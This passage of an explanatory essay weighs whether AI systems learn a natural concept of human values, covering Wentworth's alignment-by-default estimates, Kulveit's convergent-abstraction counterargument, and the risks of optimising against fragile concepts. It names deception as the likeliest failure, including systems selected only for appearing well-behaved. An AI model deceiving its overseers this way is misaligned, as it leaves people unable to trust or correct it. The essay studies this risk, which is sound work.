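If the raters pressed the wrong button 40% of the time, the advantage would last for about 2,000 comparisons, but the data would also be worse at ruling out other goals. Wentworth concedes that there may be no level of noise that works.

Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values, and a 10–20% chance that, if they did, the second step would produce an aligned system. Their product is 7–14%, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10% in the short term. Wentworth's long-term estimate was perhaps half that.

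Wentworth later said that the 70% was for a different claim, that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and the things humans care about are natural abstractions. By then, Wentworth had raised that estimate to at least 85%. The things humans care about, such as forests, friends and freedom, are the inputs to human values. A logger and a conservationist can share the concept of a forest and still disagree about whether to cut it down.

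Wentworth was less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. Replacing 70% with 85% in the original calculation would therefore be a mistake. A system could have all the inputs to human values and still lack a simple concept of the values themselves.

### Having a concept and acting on it

A system could have a perfect concept of human values and still not act on it. If human values are a natural abstraction, a system is less likely to adopt a distorted version of them as its goal by accident. But an accurate concept of what people want would also help a system deceive them, just as understanding trust helps a con artist.

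Wentworth considers deception the most likely way for alignment by default to fail, and the deception doesn't have to be intentional. If developers try many systems and keep the ones that seem to behave well, they will also keep some that only appear to behave well.

An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows how two models can use the same information differently. They translated activity from the middle of one model for use in a second model, whose later layers then predicted the next token. The prediction matched the second model's own prediction 72–88% of the time, more often than the two original models agreed with each other. When the prompt asked for the name of the AI model, Qwen's later layers output "Qwen" even though the activity came from Llama. The second model kept its own activity for all the earlier tokens, which favoured its usual predictions. Even so, the experiment suggests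 that the translated activity carried information about the text but not the first model's way of responding to it.

### Concepts that match until someone optimises for them

Kulveit presents the opposing case in *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*. The behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 has led some people to believe that training can find a general, perhaps natural, concept of goodness. Kulveit accepts that the model may be genuinely good, but argues that its concept could match the human one only in ordinary cases, much as image classifiers agree with people until tested on adversarial examples. Such a concept would seem sufficient until people relied on it heavily and something optimised hard against it.

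The damage optimisation does depends on the kind of error. Suppose an AI system scores plans by their estimated quality and chooses the one with the highest score. If its errors follow a bell curve, are unrelated to the plans' real quality and have a tenth of the variance of that quality, about 91% of the chosen plan's lead in score over an average plan will reflect better quality. But suppose one plan in a million is terrible and scores higher than any good plan. A test of 1,000 random plans has a 0.1% chance of including such a plan, while a search through 10 million will almost certainly choose one. Adversarial images show that classifiers make this second kind of error. Nobody knows how common such errors are in language models' concepts of goodness.

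The commenter on Kulveit's post who favours natural abstractions thinks language models might have an accurate concept of goodness because they have to predict what people write about it. Although this commenter otherwise expects a lot of convergence, they doubt that different kinds of agents would robustly converge on "good" as humans know it. If that doubt is right, the main reason to expect a model's concept of goodness to match the human one is its training on human data, rather than the structure of the world.

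Another commenter argues that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Human cultures would then share an idea of good that intelligent insects living in colonies might lack. Someone else replies that instincts and concepts are separate, since people understand complete selfishness and complete altruism though they are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic. If so, an AI system could learn the human concept of goodness without human instincts, but also without any motive to be good.

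Feature dictionaries don't settle the matter. Ognev and colleagues searched for features from 13 families of concepts and found six that passed their tests in all four models, including features for both ends of a scale from positive to negative. This is probably the closest thing to a shared value concept in these studies, but it isn't the same as moral goodness, because a text can be very positive about something cruel.

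### What people would do differently

Kulveit applies the disagreement to several decisions about AI. One is how much to use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to get higher scores for its behaviour. Another is whether to let AI systems help align their successors. The table fills in what each view would recommend, and the first and last rows extend the argument beyond Kulveit's post:

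| Decision | If the concept is natural | If it is convergent only under similar pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a labelled feature in a new model | Reasonable by default for general, capable models | Check it again whenever the data, goals or design change |
| More reinforcement learning | Less worrying, if the system acts on the right concept | Risky, because training may exploit the differences from the human concept |
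| Letting AI systems align their successors | More promising | Small differences may grow with each generation |
| Handing important decisions to AI systems | More likely to turn out well | Keep people in control |
| Research priorities | Find the concept and connect it to the system's goals | Find out which changes break the concept |

If models become more alike as they improve, as the Platonic representation hypothesis holds, there is some reason to reuse interpretability tools across models. The hypothesis is much less useful for judging whether to hand decisions over to AI, because two systems can have the same representational geometry and still act differently.

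People could make the mistake of trusting an AI system too little as well as too much. Kulveit points out that if a system has learned a general concept of goodness, people might do harm by refusing to hand over decisions, or by retraining it to serve narrower goals. Wentworth adds that if alignment by default worked, the system could design its successors without errors growing from one generation to the next. But people would have no sure way to tell whether it had worked.

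Kulveit doesn't know which view is right, but researchers could look for evidence before making decisions that are hard to reverse. They could search for actions that a model rates as extremely good, ask people to judge them, and repeat the test with stronger searches and after each round of training. If people soon disagreed with the model, its concept of good would be too fragile to rely on. Continued agreement would be encouraging, but the search might have been too weak, just as standard attacks made the multi-resolution classifier look far more robust than it was.
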